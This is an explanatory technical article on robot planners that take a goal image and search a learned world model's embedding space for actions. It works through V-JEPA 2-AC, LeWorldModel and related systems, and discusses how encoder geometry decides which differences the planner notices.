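# Goal Images and Goal Embeddings as Objectives for World-Model Planners

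## World models, embeddings and goal images

Some robots and simulated agents receive their task as a goal image, a picture of the state they should bring about. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions that would lead to that state. It cannot try every sequence on the real robot, so it relies on a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from a given action. The idea of using predictions to choose actions comes from the control theory of the 1960s and 1970s. At that time, engineers mostly wrote the model by hand as equations or a simulator (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *stable-worldmodel*). Recent world models learn from recordings instead, typically camera video with a log of the agent's actions between frames.

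A robot arm might have to put a mug on a shelf. A camera films the counter, the shelf and the arm. The operator's only instruction to the robot is a photograph, taken by the same camera, of the mug already on the shelf.

### From images to predictions

A camera frame of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, few of which relate to the mug. An encoder is a neural network that turns the frame into another list of numbers, called the frame's embedding (or latent state), which the rest of the system uses in place of the image. Embeddings vary widely in length. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses each frame to 192 numbers, while *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and keeps 384 numbers for each, about 75,000 in all. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, so none of them represents the height of the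 mug unless training happens to produce one that does.

The predictor takes an embedding and an action and computes the embedding of the next frame. With $o_t$ for the image at time $t$ and $a_t$ for the action:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a prediction. *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "world model" to mean the encoder and predictor together. Feeding each prediction back into the predictor with the next action gives a forecast several steps long. If a candidate plan for the arm is to close the gripper, lift and swing left, the forecast ends in an embedding that should resemble the one the encoder would compute from a photograph taken after those movements. The planner doesn't need that photograph. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel both have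 a decoder that turns embeddings back into images, but only so that people can inspect the predictions.

### Training a JEPA without collapse

Most planners in this research are JEPAs (joint-embedding predictive architectures), which learn to predict embeddings instead of pixels. Yann LeCun proposed the design in 2022 as part of a wider plan for autonomous machines.

For the arm, one step of training goes as follows. The training program draws two consecutive frames from the recordings, along with the action between them, and the encoder embeds both frames. From the first embedding and the action, the predictor computes a guess at the second embedding. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the target:

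$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The program then adjusts the weights of the networks so that the loss shrinks a little, and repeats this with other frames.

A model that predicts the next image directly spends capacity on pixel differences that an encoder is free to drop. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) gives the example of two image patches that show the same object but differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting, texture or compression. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a field, where the path of a moving object is predictable but the exact place of each blade of grass is not. In the kitchen, the exact shape of the steam over the mug is also unpredictable.

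However, the prediction loss doesn't limit how much detail the encoder can drop. The prediction target is itself an output of the encoder, so if the encoder gives every image the same embedding, the predictor can output that one vector and the loss is exactly zero. Researchers call this collapse. Models that predict pixels don't have this problem, because their target is the actual next frame, which doesn't depend on an encoder. A collapsed encoder is useless for planning because a mug on the shelf and a mug in pieces on the floor have the same embedding, so every plan appears to reach the goal.

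One remedy is to keep the encoder fixed during training. Zhou and colleagues freeze DINOv2, an encoder already trained on a very large collection of images, and train only the predictor and a few small components. The targets no longer change, and a constant prediction now has a high loss. Assran and colleagues took the same approach with V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-control version of V-JEPA 2. They first trained a video encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having a predictor fill in the embeddings of those parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, which takes actions into account, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

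Freezing the encoder shifts the problem to the encoder's earlier training. The first stage of training V-JEPA 2 carried the same risk as training any JEPA. Assran and colleagues addressed it by computing the targets with a second copy of the encoder, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's, and by blocking the training signal from flowing through that second copy. This method works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that theorists have only a limited understanding of why. A frozen encoder also restricts the world model to whatever the encoder's earlier training captured.

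The other remedy is to train encoder and predictor together and add a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalizes collapse. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, write the general form as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(z)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the regularizer $\mathcal{R}$. PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), from Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, uses several such terms. A variance term penalizes any coordinate of the embedding that barely changes from one example to another, and a covariance term penalizes coordinates that duplicate each other. A further term requires a small network to work out, from two consecutive embeddings, which action came between them. Maes and colleagues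 count seven terms in PLDM's loss, with six weights to tune.

LeWorldModel uses only one regularizer, SIGReg, which projects a batch of embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the projections in each direction depart from a standard normal distribution. The Cramér-Wold theorem guarantees that if the projections onto every possible direction are standard normal, the full distribution of embeddings is a multivariate standard normal. An encoder with constant output fails the test in every direction, because its projections onto any given direction are all the same number.

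Terver and colleagues tested how much these terms matter on a navigation task in which a dot must find a door between two rooms. Their full model reached the goal in 97% of trials. Removing the term that recovers the action cut success to 1%, and removing either the variance or the covariance term cut it by about 50 percentage points. They attribute the fall to 1% to spurious correlations. For instance, the position of the walls differs between episodes but stays fixed within one, so an embedding that recorded only the walls would be varied and perfectly predictable but would leave out the dot.

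### The goal as a point in embedding space

Sobal and colleagues state the goal-reaching problem formally. The agent has a fixed dataset of trajectories $(s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T)$, states and actions in order, with no record of which states were good. At test time it receives a goal state $s_g$, and the measure of success is all or nothing:

$$r_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = s_g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

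A search can do little with such a measure, since nearly every plan scores zero and the zeros give no hint of which plan came closest. The planner therefore works with a distance. It passes the goal image $o_g$ through the same encoder to obtain the goal embedding $z_g$, and looks for the actions whose predicted outcome lies nearest to it:

$$z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g), \qquad a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

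Here $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in the forecast, and the planner minimizes the latent distance. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel use this form, which makes the task an end-state goal, so two plans that end in the same embedding score the same, whatever happened on the way. PLDM adds up the distance at every step of the forecast. In either case the photograph of the mug influences the plan only through $z_g$. The formal problem is to reach the right state, but the planner looks for a nearby embedding. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that these two objectives can differ even when the encoder has avoided collapse.

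The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples again around them. Most systems use it within model-predictive control (MPC). The robot carries out the first action or actions of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again, so forecast errors do not accumulate. If the goal is too far off for one forecast, the operator can supply subgoal images, such as a picture of the gripper closed around the mug.

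### The usual test tasks

The mug on the shelf is harder than most of what researchers test. Five simulated benchmarks recur in the literature:

- Push-T: a dot on a flat surface pushes a T-shaped block into the position and angle that the goal image shows.
- Two-Room: a dot travels from one room to a given spot in another, through the only door in the wall between them.
- PointMaze: a ball with momentum, which the agent steers by applying force, moves through a maze to a target.
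- Meta-World: a simulated robot arm does a variety of tabletop jobs, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.
- OGBench-Cube: a simulated arm picks up a cube and sets it down at a target location, which comes closest to the mug.

### Pictures instead of rewards

A more familiar way to specify an artificial agent's task is with a reward, a number that rates each state or action. For the mug, a programmer might define the reward as minus the distance between mug and shelf, with a bonus if the mug is upright. This formula needs the mug's coordinates, which a camera does not supply, and the next task needs another formula. Alternatively, a network can learn the reward from examples that people have labelled. In *Visual Foresight*, Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on a few pictures of success and used it to rate predicted images. Such a classifier can cover a whole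 class of outcomes, such as the mug anywhere on the shelf, while a goal image shows exactly one. But unlike a goal image, it requires new examples and new training for each task.

Rewards can also shape the world model itself. The well-known world-model systems DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn to predict rewards along with the future, which Zhou and colleagues criticize because it ties the model to particular tasks. They retrained both systems without rewards and gave them goals to reach by planning. On Push-T, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of trials, DreamerV3 in 30% and TD-MPC2 in none, but in a two-room task DreamerV3 succeeded every time, against 96% for DINO-WM. Zhou and colleagues attribute TD-MPC2's failure to the missing reward signal, which it needs to learn good embeddings. The comparison is therefore good evidence that such systems depend on rewards, but it provides little evidence of how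 they would perform with them.

Researchers like goal images largely because nobody has to label the training data and any recorded frame can serve as a goal. The robots of Ebert and colleagues collected their data unattended, with random movements, and nobody reset the scene between attempts. To test LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues pick a random moment in a recording as the start and, in most of their tasks, the frame 25 steps later as the goal. This also guarantees that the goal is reachable. The operator with the mug has no such guarantee. For a new arrangement of the kitchen, someone has to put the mug on the shelf first and take the picture, or produce the picture some other way.

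The same trained model can then be used for many goals. Sobal and colleagues note that a new task requires only a new cost function, with no retraining. They demonstrate this by flipping the sign of the distance, which makes the agent avoid a given state instead of seeking it. The model does need training recordings that cover the relevant situations. When Zhou and colleagues increased DINO-WM's training set from 200 to 18,500 Push-T trajectories, its success rate rose from 8% to 92%.

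### From visual foresight to the models of 2026

The modern lineage starts with Finn and Levine's *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016), although their robot did not use a goal image. The user marked a pixel on an object and the place where that pixel should go. Ten robot arms had made 50,000 pushes at hundreds of objects, and a network learned from the recordings to predict future video frames and the motion of each pixel. CEM then chose the pushes, replanning constantly. The marked pixels started an average of 5.1 pixels from their targets and ended 2.5 away, compared with 3.2 for the best of three simple baselines. Finn and Levine credit earlier work, from 2011 on, with setting goals by image in a learned embedding, but say it used simple synthetic images or did not extend to new objects.

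Two years later Ebert and colleagues explained why a planner can't rely on comparing predicted and goal images pixel by pixel. The robot's arm and its shadow take up far more of the picture than the object does, so the planner tends to move the arm to its position in the goal image and leave the object alone. In the kitchen, the arm would stop beside the shelf with the mug still on the counter. To avoid this, they proposed using marked pixels, marked pixels combined with a goal image, or the classifier.

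Another way is to compare embeddings, as the JEPA planners do. DINO-WM appeared in November 2024. PLDM followed in February 2025, with tests on 23 datasets against five reinforcement-learning methods, which learn a policy instead of planning with a model. In June 2025, V-JEPA 2-AC applied the approach to real robot arms in two laboratories whose robots had supplied none of its training data. That December, Terver and colleagues named the family JEPA-WMs and compared its design choices one at a time.

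LeWorldModel came out in March 2026. It has 15 million parameters, trains on a single GPU in a few hours and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It beat both PLDM and DINO-WM on Push-T and fell slightly behind DINO-WM on OGBench-Cube, but it lost to both on Two-Room, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that the regularizer hurt it on Two-Room by forcing embeddings to spread out in 192 dimensions, when the dot in that task has only two coordinates. Hu and colleagues modified the model's training in August 2026. In October, *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of how world models generalize beyond expert recordings, included it alongside the Sensorimotor World Model, another JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together but prevents collapse in a different way.

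## From a goal image to a robot's actions

V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in June 2025, is a good system to follow from start to finish because Assran and colleagues ran it on real robots and published the settings. They used Franka arms, a common laboratory model with seven joints, fitted with two-finger grippers.

### The encoder and the predictor

The encoder has about a billion parameters, which stay fixed. It divides a 256 × 256 pixel camera image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes 1,408 numbers for each patch. The embedding is therefore a 16 × 16 × 1,408 feature map of about 360,000 numbers, more than the image contains.

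The robot recordings come from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer Franka arms by remote control. Assran and colleagues used just under 62 hours of these recordings, in four-second clips at four frames per second. They used no task or success labels, and some recordings show failed attempts. Each frame comes with seven numbers that describe the robot's hand: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next, such as moving five centimetres to the left while closing the gripper. A separate controller works out how the joints have to move.

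The predictor is a transformer with about 300 million parameters. It computes the next feature map from the feature maps, hand states and actions so far. Its training loss has two terms, both L1 distances (the sum of absolute differences between predicted and actual values). The first term measures the error in predictions one frame ahead. The second measures the error two frames ahead when the predictor takes its own output as input, so that it also learns to work from its own slightly wrong forecasts.

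### From latent distance to an action

The cost of a sequence of $T$ actions is the L1 distance between the feature map that the predictor forecasts after those actions and the goal embedding $z_g$:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert \hat z_{k+T} - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $k$ is the current time step. The planner minimizes this cost with CEM. In each round, it samples candidates from a normal distribution, then uses the mean and standard deviation of the best few for the next round's distribution.

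A small example with invented numbers shows one round. Suppose that an action has a single coordinate, the number of centimetres the hand moves to the right, and that an embedding has two. The current embedding is (2, 1), and for every centimetre the predictor adds 0.5 to the first number and 0.1 to the second. The goal embedding is (4.5, 1.5). The planner starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and draws six actions:

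| Action (cm) | Predicted embedding | L1 distance to goal | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 6.0 | no |
| −2 | (1.0, 0.8) | 4.2 | no |
| 1 | (2.5, 1.1) | 2.4 | no |
| 3 | (3.5, 1.3) | 1.2 | yes |
| 6 | (5.0, 1.6) | 0.6 | yes |
| 8 | (6.0, 1.8) | 1.8 | yes |

The three actions it keeps have a mean of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 2.5, so the second round samples around 5.7 cm with a narrower spread. If that round draws 2.5, 4.5, 5.2, 6.1, 7.4 and 9.0, the best three are 4.5, 5.2 and 6.1, with a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The search is approaching 5 cm, where the distance is zero, although no sample has been exactly 5.

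In the robot trials, the planner ran ten rounds of 800 candidates for each action, or 8,000 forecasts, and kept 10 candidates per round. The horizon $T$ was 1, so it compared single actions rather than sequences. Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because larger ones are rare in the training data. Terver and colleagues report in their December 2025 study of JEPA-WMs that the search covers only the hand's position and the gripper, so the planner never turns the wrist.

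The system depends on a form of MPC that replans after every action. Assran and colleagues published a map of the cost for one reaching task in which the goal was 10 cm from the start along one axis. The cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 cm in the right direction, so a robot that executed this one action and stopped would end up halfway. When the robot replans from a new picture after every action, the same error mostly just slows it down. If the arm covered half the remaining distance at each step, it would be 5 cm away after one action, 2.5 cm after two and little more than 1 cm after three. In the three reaching tasks plotted in the paper, the hand came closer with every step and ended less than 4 cm from its target.

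### Trials in two laboratories

Assran and colleagues ran each task ten times in each of the two laboratories, varying the object's position and the arm's starting pose. Each arm had one ordinary, uncalibrated colour camera. "Reach with object" means carrying an object already in the gripper to a given place.

The main baseline was Octo, a vision-language-action model (VLA). VLAs are robot policies that take images and a written instruction and output actions, with no search. Octo also accepts a goal image in place of the instruction, and Assran and colleagues used it that way. They had trained it further on all of Droid, on top of the million or more robot recordings from its original training. The success rates are averages over the two laboratories:

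| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp box | 25% | 0% |
| Reach with cup | 75% | 15% |
| Reach with box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick-and-place, cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick-and-place, box | 65% | 10% |

Both systems can move an empty gripper to a position shown in a goal image, but they differ once the gripper has to hold an object. To grasp the cup, the robot usually put one finger inside it and pinched the rim, and small errors made it miss. The robot could grasp the box in more ways, but the box left little room between the fingers, so the robot had to open the gripper wide enough.

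Each average comes from 20 runs. The 65% success rate for grasping the cup, or 13 successes out of 20, has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 82%. Octo's 15% is well outside that interval, but 20 runs are too few to establish smaller differences. Oddly, pick-and-place succeeded more often than grasping alone, even though it includes a grasp. The tasks had different goal images and separate trials, so the rows of the table are not successive stages of a single task.

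Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video-generation model that they trained further to predict the results of robot actions. With the same planner and graphics card, Cosmos took 4 minutes to choose an action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. At that speed, a pick-and-place job would take more than an hour. Because Cosmos was so slow, its planner considered only 80 candidates per round instead of 800, so the gap in speed per forecast is about 150-fold. In the one laboratory where both ran, Cosmos reached the target in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place. Some of its failures may come from the smaller search.

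### What the operators supplied besides a picture

For the grasping and reaching tasks, the system received a single goal image. For pick-and-place, it received three: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4. People chose the images and the schedule, so they also determined the order of the subtasks. At 16 seconds per action, the 18 steps take nearly five minutes of computation.

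Success depended heavily on the two subgoal images. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes the same kind of task on a real Franka arm with only the final image. Planning with V-JEPA 2-AC alone never succeeded at pick-and-place. The paper adds a second, coarser level of planning that finds the intermediate targets itself, and with it the robot could do the job from one image. This removes the need for handmade subgoals, but someone still has to produce the final image.

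Producing a goal image can take some work. For the real-robot tests in *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of larger latent world models, the experimenters got the goal image by moving the arm through a programmed motion and placing the object in the grasping position by hand.

The position of the camera also mattered. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked, then kept the camera there for all the experiments. The model has to infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the robot, and the image alone isn't enough when the base of the arm is out of view, as it often is. To measure the effect, the researchers moved the camera around the table and had the arm make about 200 random movements at each position. For each movement, they compared the true action with the one the planner would have inferred from the pictures before and after. The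 mean error was about 1.6 cm on movements of about 5 cm, mostly because the inferred directions rotated steadily as the camera moved. A robot could therefore measure the rotation with a few random movements and correct for it, but the published trials didn't include this step.

The paper lists the camera as one of three limits. The second is long tasks, where forecast errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. The third is the goal image, because outside the laboratory it may be more natural to state goals in another form, such as language. The paper leaves the connection to language models for future work. More than a year later, *H-JEPA* (2026), another hierarchical planner, still lists goals stated in words as a direction for research.

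### Which design choices matter

V-JEPA 2-AC combines many design choices, and its trials can't show which ones helped. The JEPA-WMs study by Terver and colleagues instead starts from a small version of DINO-WM and changes one component at a time. The tests cover simulated navigation, Push-T, reaching tasks in Meta-World, a simulated kitchen called Robocasa and 16 videos of a real Franka arm. No robot moves in the video test, which scores how close the planned actions come to the recorded ones, up to a maximum of 80.

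The search procedure made the largest difference. The latent distance is differentiable, so a planner can also follow its gradient, adjusting the actions in small steps that reduce the distance. With DINO-WM on a Meta-World reaching task, gradient descent succeeded in 62% of trials and CEM in 45%. On a task with a wall and a door, CEM succeeded in 64% and gradient descent in 0.1%. Under gradient descent, the dot controlled by the planner ran into the wall or drifted to the edge of the image, where no small change to its actions reduced the distance. CEM was the best procedure overall, but its success rate was "very sensitive" to settings such as the number of candidates. Part of any published difference between two world models may therefore come from how carefully the planner was tuned.

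L2 distance, which squares differences and so gives large ones more weight, nearly always did better than the L1 distance that V-JEPA 2-AC uses. Switching from L1 to L2 raised the success rate of the study's own best model on the wall task from 47% to 79%. On the real-arm videos, the switch raised V-JEPA 2-AC's score from 38.5 to 42.9 but slightly lowered DINO-WM's.

DINO encoders, which were trained on still images, outperformed both V-JEPA encoders, which were trained on video. Terver and colleagues suggest that DINO separates objects from their surroundings more finely, which helps when an error of a few centimetres can make a grasp miss. Larger models improved results only on real recordings. They sometimes worsened results on the simulated tasks, apparently because a larger embedding makes neighbouring states harder to tell apart. Relative to its overall size, the distance to the goal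 varied about ten times less with the large encoder than with the small one.

Measurements of the robot's own position helped wherever the study tested them. Without them, many Meta-World trials failed because the arm reached the goal quickly and then swung back and forth around it. But a planner that uses these measurements needs the operator to supply the arm's position at the goal along with the goal image.

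Terver and colleagues also found a mistake in the code behind the V-JEPA 2-AC results. In the second term of the training loss, the target was one frame too early, so the predictor learned to repeat the frame it had just predicted. After they corrected this and retrained the model, it scored much higher on the real-arm videos than the published version. The robot trials in the two laboratories therefore probably understate what the method can do. When Terver and colleagues turned the forecasts back into images, the flawed model's looked about as good as the corrected model's, so a convincing-looking forecast is weak evidence that a model plans well.

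Their own best model shows this as well. It scored 48.2 on the videos, against 42.9 for V-JEPA 2-AC and 39.4 for DINO-WM, but its most frequent failure there was a wrong forecast of how the arm and an object would interact. In a simulated bin-picking task, the forecast for one plan showed the object in the gripper and had a low latent distance to the goal, but when the simulator executed the plan, the arm reached the target without the object.

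### Success rates and speed in late 2026

Most of the actions CEM tries are useless because it starts from random movements around zero. LeWorldModel's planner tests 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, so it computes 9,000 forecasts for each plan. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) replaces this search with learned proposals. Its model has about 17 million parameters and jointly learns an encoder, a predictor and a generator of plausible actions.

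To train the generator, the program mixes a recorded action sequence with random noise. The network receives the recent embeddings, the goal embedding and the number of steps left, and learns which way to move the noisy sequence to recover the recorded one. At test time it starts from pure noise and arrives at a plausible sequence in eight small steps. The planner generates a set of such sequences, forecasts where each one leads and improves them all with five steps of gradient descent on the latent distance. It keeps the best, executes the first five actions and plans again. Gradient descent did badly on the wall task of Terver and colleagues when it started from arbitrary actions. Here it starts from actions that already resemble a solution, with a small penalty for moving far from them.

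Over ten simulated tasks, LeWAM reached the goal in 93.5% of trials and LeWorldModel with CEM in 50.9%. The gap was widest on a task in which two arms work together, with 83.3% against 2.8%. In nine of the ten tasks the goal was the frame 25 steps later in a recording. Fu and colleagues then moved the goal further away in four tasks. In Scene, an arm handles a cube, a drawer, a window and buttons, and in Puzzle it presses buttons in a grid:

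| Task | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 94.7% | 43.3% | 68.7% | 2.7% |
| Cube | 100% | 82.0% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Scene | 82.7% | 56.0% | 44.7% | 36.0% |
| Puzzle | 74.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 0.7% |

At 100 steps, the average success rate is 46.2% for LeWAM and 10.9% for the other method. LeWAM also loses more than half of its success on Push-T and nearly all of it on Puzzle. Its generator needs the number of steps to the goal, which the test can supply because start and goal come from the same recording, but an operator with a photograph may not know it.

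Fu and colleagues also checked how often a robot that does nothing would pass. A trial on the Cube task usually counts as a success if the cube is within 4 cm of its target. With goals 25 steps away, a motionless arm succeeded in 42.7% of trials, because in many of them the cube hardly had to move. When they also required the gripper to be within 4 cm of its position in the goal image, the figure fell to 2.7%. Earlier results on this task with nearby goals may therefore be inflated. On a task of hanging up a tool, doing nothing still passed in 22.7% of trials, only 12.7 percentage points below LeWorldModel's 35.4%.

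The gain in speed is larger than the gain in success. On the same processor, LeWAM made 52.5 plans per second and LeWorldModel made 1.62, so LeWAM was about 32 times as fast. In November 2026, *Fast-JEPA* reported average planning times of 11 to 13 milliseconds on simulated tasks. V-JEPA 2-AC had needed 16 seconds for one action, but it is a much larger model, ran on a different graphics card and controlled a real arm. In simulation, at least, computing time is no longer much of an obstacle to planning with goal images.

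Some planners still use subgoal images. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), a model that represents a scene as separate objects, controls a simulated arm and receives a goal image for each stage of a task. It completed 86.1% of 108 cases, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a successor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2.1 failed every attempt at the placing tasks, even with subgoal images.

Progress on physical robots is harder to judge. Fu and colleagues ran LeWAM on a real arm, but without goal images or planning. The generator alone produced the actions, after training on demonstrations of each task. It succeeded in 33.3% of trials, compared with 28.9% for π0.5, a recent VLA, and 38.9% for Diffusion Policy, an established method for imitating demonstrations. *Traj-LeWM* (2026), which changes LeWorldModel's cost function to take the path into account, planned from goal images on a real Franka arm. The goals were only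 1.5 seconds ahead in a recording, and a trial succeeded if the arm brought its joints close to their recorded angles without a collision. Traj-LeWM succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and had two collisions, while LeWorldModel succeeded in 10 and had four.

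## What the encoder ignores and what it weighs

In all of these systems, the planner compares a predicted outcome with the goal only through their embeddings. If two scenes have the same embedding, the planner cannot prefer one to the other. If their embeddings differ only slightly, the planner can prefer one, but it will choose the other whenever doing so lets it reduce the distance to the goal embedding more in some other way.

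Suppose the photograph shows the mug on the shelf with its handle pointing right. If the encoder doesn't represent the handle's direction, a mug with its handle pointing left matches perfectly. If the encoder represents it weakly, the match is imperfect, but the planner may still leave the handle pointing left when turning the mug would move the arm a few centimetres from where it is in the photograph.

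### Scenes with the same embedding

Every image $o$ belongs to a set of images that share its embedding:

$$[o] = \{\, o' : \mathrm{enc}(o') = \mathrm{enc}(o) \,\}$$

An operator who supplies the goal image $o_g$ is in effect asking for any scene in $[o_g]$, because every image in that set has the same embedding as the goal. L1, L2 and any other cost function computed from the embeddings can't distinguish these images, so more CEM samples or a better predictor won't help. The encoder is invariant to any difference between images in the same set. Collapse is the extreme case, where one set contains every image.

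Two embeddings are rarely identical, but a planner can't reliably rank outcomes whose embeddings differ by less than the usual forecast error. If an upright mug and a tipped mug have embeddings that close, the two outcomes belong to the same set for practical purposes.

To find out what an encoder has dropped, researchers train a probe, a small model that tries to recover a physical quantity from the embedding. They score it by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. When Hu and colleagues probed LeWorldModel on OGBench-Cube, a linear probe recovered the cube's position with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. They described the gripper's rotation $\varphi$ by two numbers, $\cos 2\varphi$ and $\sin 2\varphi$. The linear probe recovered the cosine with an $R^2$ of 0.76 but scored −0.26 on the sine, and a small neural network did little better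 on the sine, at −0.04. The cosine is the same for equal clockwise and anticlockwise turns, so the embedding apparently records roughly how far the gripper has turned but not which way. A goal image showing the gripper turned 30 degrees to the left would then nearly match one showing it turned 30 degrees to the right.

### How training and image size fix these sets

Some differences are lost to image resolution, however the encoder is trained. LeWorldModel's images are 224 pixels wide. If the picture spans 1.12 metres of the kitchen, each pixel covers 5 millimetres, and a hairline crack in the mug hardly changes any pixel.

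Compression into a short embedding can lose more information. *ATLAS* (2026) examines this indirectly, by measuring how well a scene's distance from the training data predicts planning failure. On Push-T, it reports a score of 0.76 when distance is computed from the encoder's averaged patch features and 0.44 when it is computed from the final embedding that the planner uses, where 0.5 is chance.

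The recordings strongly affect an encoder that is trained together with its predictor. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on a task in which the agent steers a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces on its own. Across pairs of frames, latent distance had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the change in the white ball's position and −0.0008 with the change in the red ball's. The regularizer had spread the embeddings out well, but latent distance did not track the one object that the agent controls. Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder lazy, because it captures only what it needs to keep the prediction loss low. Their measurement can't establish whether the embedding omits the red ball or only gives it very little weight, since both would produce a correlation near zero.

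*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a similar failure in a task where the agent pushes small objects. LeWorldModel succeeded in 0.5% of trials. Doubling the size of the objects did not improve the success rate, but it rose to 53% when more of the image changed with the agent's actions. The same failure could occur with a mug that takes up little of the picture and rarely moves in the recordings, however much the operator cares about it.

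Augmentations, which are altered copies of training images, also create invariances. Many image encoders learn by giving two altered copies of a picture similar embeddings, so if the copies differ in brightness, the encoder learns to ignore brightness. *UniJEPA* (Lanji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model to predict how changes in brightness, contrast and colour affect the embedding, and argues that this makes the encoder ignore them. This does not necessarily follow, because the predictor receives the alteration as an input and could learn to predict an embedding that changes with it. Planning success was 75.8% with this training and 74.1% without it, a difference too small to settle whether the encoder ignores these changes.

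### Dropping patches to save time

A planner can also discard parts of an image after the encoder has processed it. DINO-WM, for example, is slow because it forecasts every patch. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning*, trained a version of this model to work with any random subset. If $S$ is the set of patches that the planner keeps, the cost becomes

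$$\sum_{i \in S} \lVert \hat z_{H,i} - z_{g,i} \rVert^2$$

and differences that appear only in the other patches have no effect on it. Success rates fell gradually at first and then steeply:

| Patches in the forecast | PointMaze | Push-T | Granular |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.3% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Random half | 100% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Random 30% | 70.0% | 28.3% | 55.0% |
| One summary vector for the whole image | 96.7% | 43.3% | 20.0% |

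In Granular, the agent moves a mass of loose particles. The Granular results come from only 20 trials, compared with 60 for the other two tasks, so the difference between using all the patches and using half could be due to chance. Dropping half the patches cut planning time on Push-T from 173 to 82 seconds per iteration. The summary vector is faster still and good enough for finding a ball in a maze, but it loses most of the detail about where the particles lie.

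Chun and colleagues also found that choosing patches at random worked as well as more sophisticated selection methods, or better. They say this is because a fixed score of each patch's importance doesn't follow the scene as it changes, a problem they call a blind spot. In the kitchen, selecting by such a score might keep the patches that show the mug on the counter and drop the empty stretch of shelf, so the planner couldn't check whether the mug arrives there. A random choice can drop the same stretch of shelf, but the planner draws a new subset each time it replans, so the gap doesn't last.

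### Differences that count for little

An encoder can record a quantity perfectly and still leave it with almost no influence on the plan. Take an embedding with two coordinates, where $a$ is the distance in centimetres between the arm and its place in the goal image and $m$ is the same for the mug:

$$z = (a,\; 0.1\,m), \qquad z_g = (0, 0)$$

Multiplying the second coordinate by ten gives the mug's exact position. Suppose one plan puts the mug exactly on target but leaves the arm 5 cm from its place in the photograph, for a squared distance of $5^2 = 25$. Another plan puts the arm exactly in place but leaves the mug 20 cm from the target, for a squared distance of $(0.1 \times 20)^2 = 4$. The planner picks the second plan, which misplaces the mug, because its squared distance is smaller.

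Hu and colleagues call a direction's average contribution to squared distance its metric leverage. For two independently drawn embeddings, it is twice the variance $\lambda_j$ along that direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c_j - c'_j)^2\big] = 2\lambda_j$$

If the arm and mug positions both vary with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the arm's coordinate has a variance of 100 and the mug's has a variance of 1. Their leverages are 200 and 2, so the mug accounts for about 1% of the average squared distance. Hu and colleagues prove that a linear formula can recover the state exactly from an embedding even when the correlation between latent distance and differences in that state is arbitrarily close to zero. For the two-coordinate example, with normally distributed positions, their formula for the correlation gives 0.01.

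The weights would not affect a perfect planner with a reachable goal, because a plan that puts both the arm and the mug in place has the minimum distance of zero under any weights. They matter in practice because real planners search only a few steps ahead, try a limited number of plans and rely on imperfect forecasts. In the example, a forecast error of 0.5 in each coordinate amounts to half a centimetre for the arm but 5 cm for the mug.

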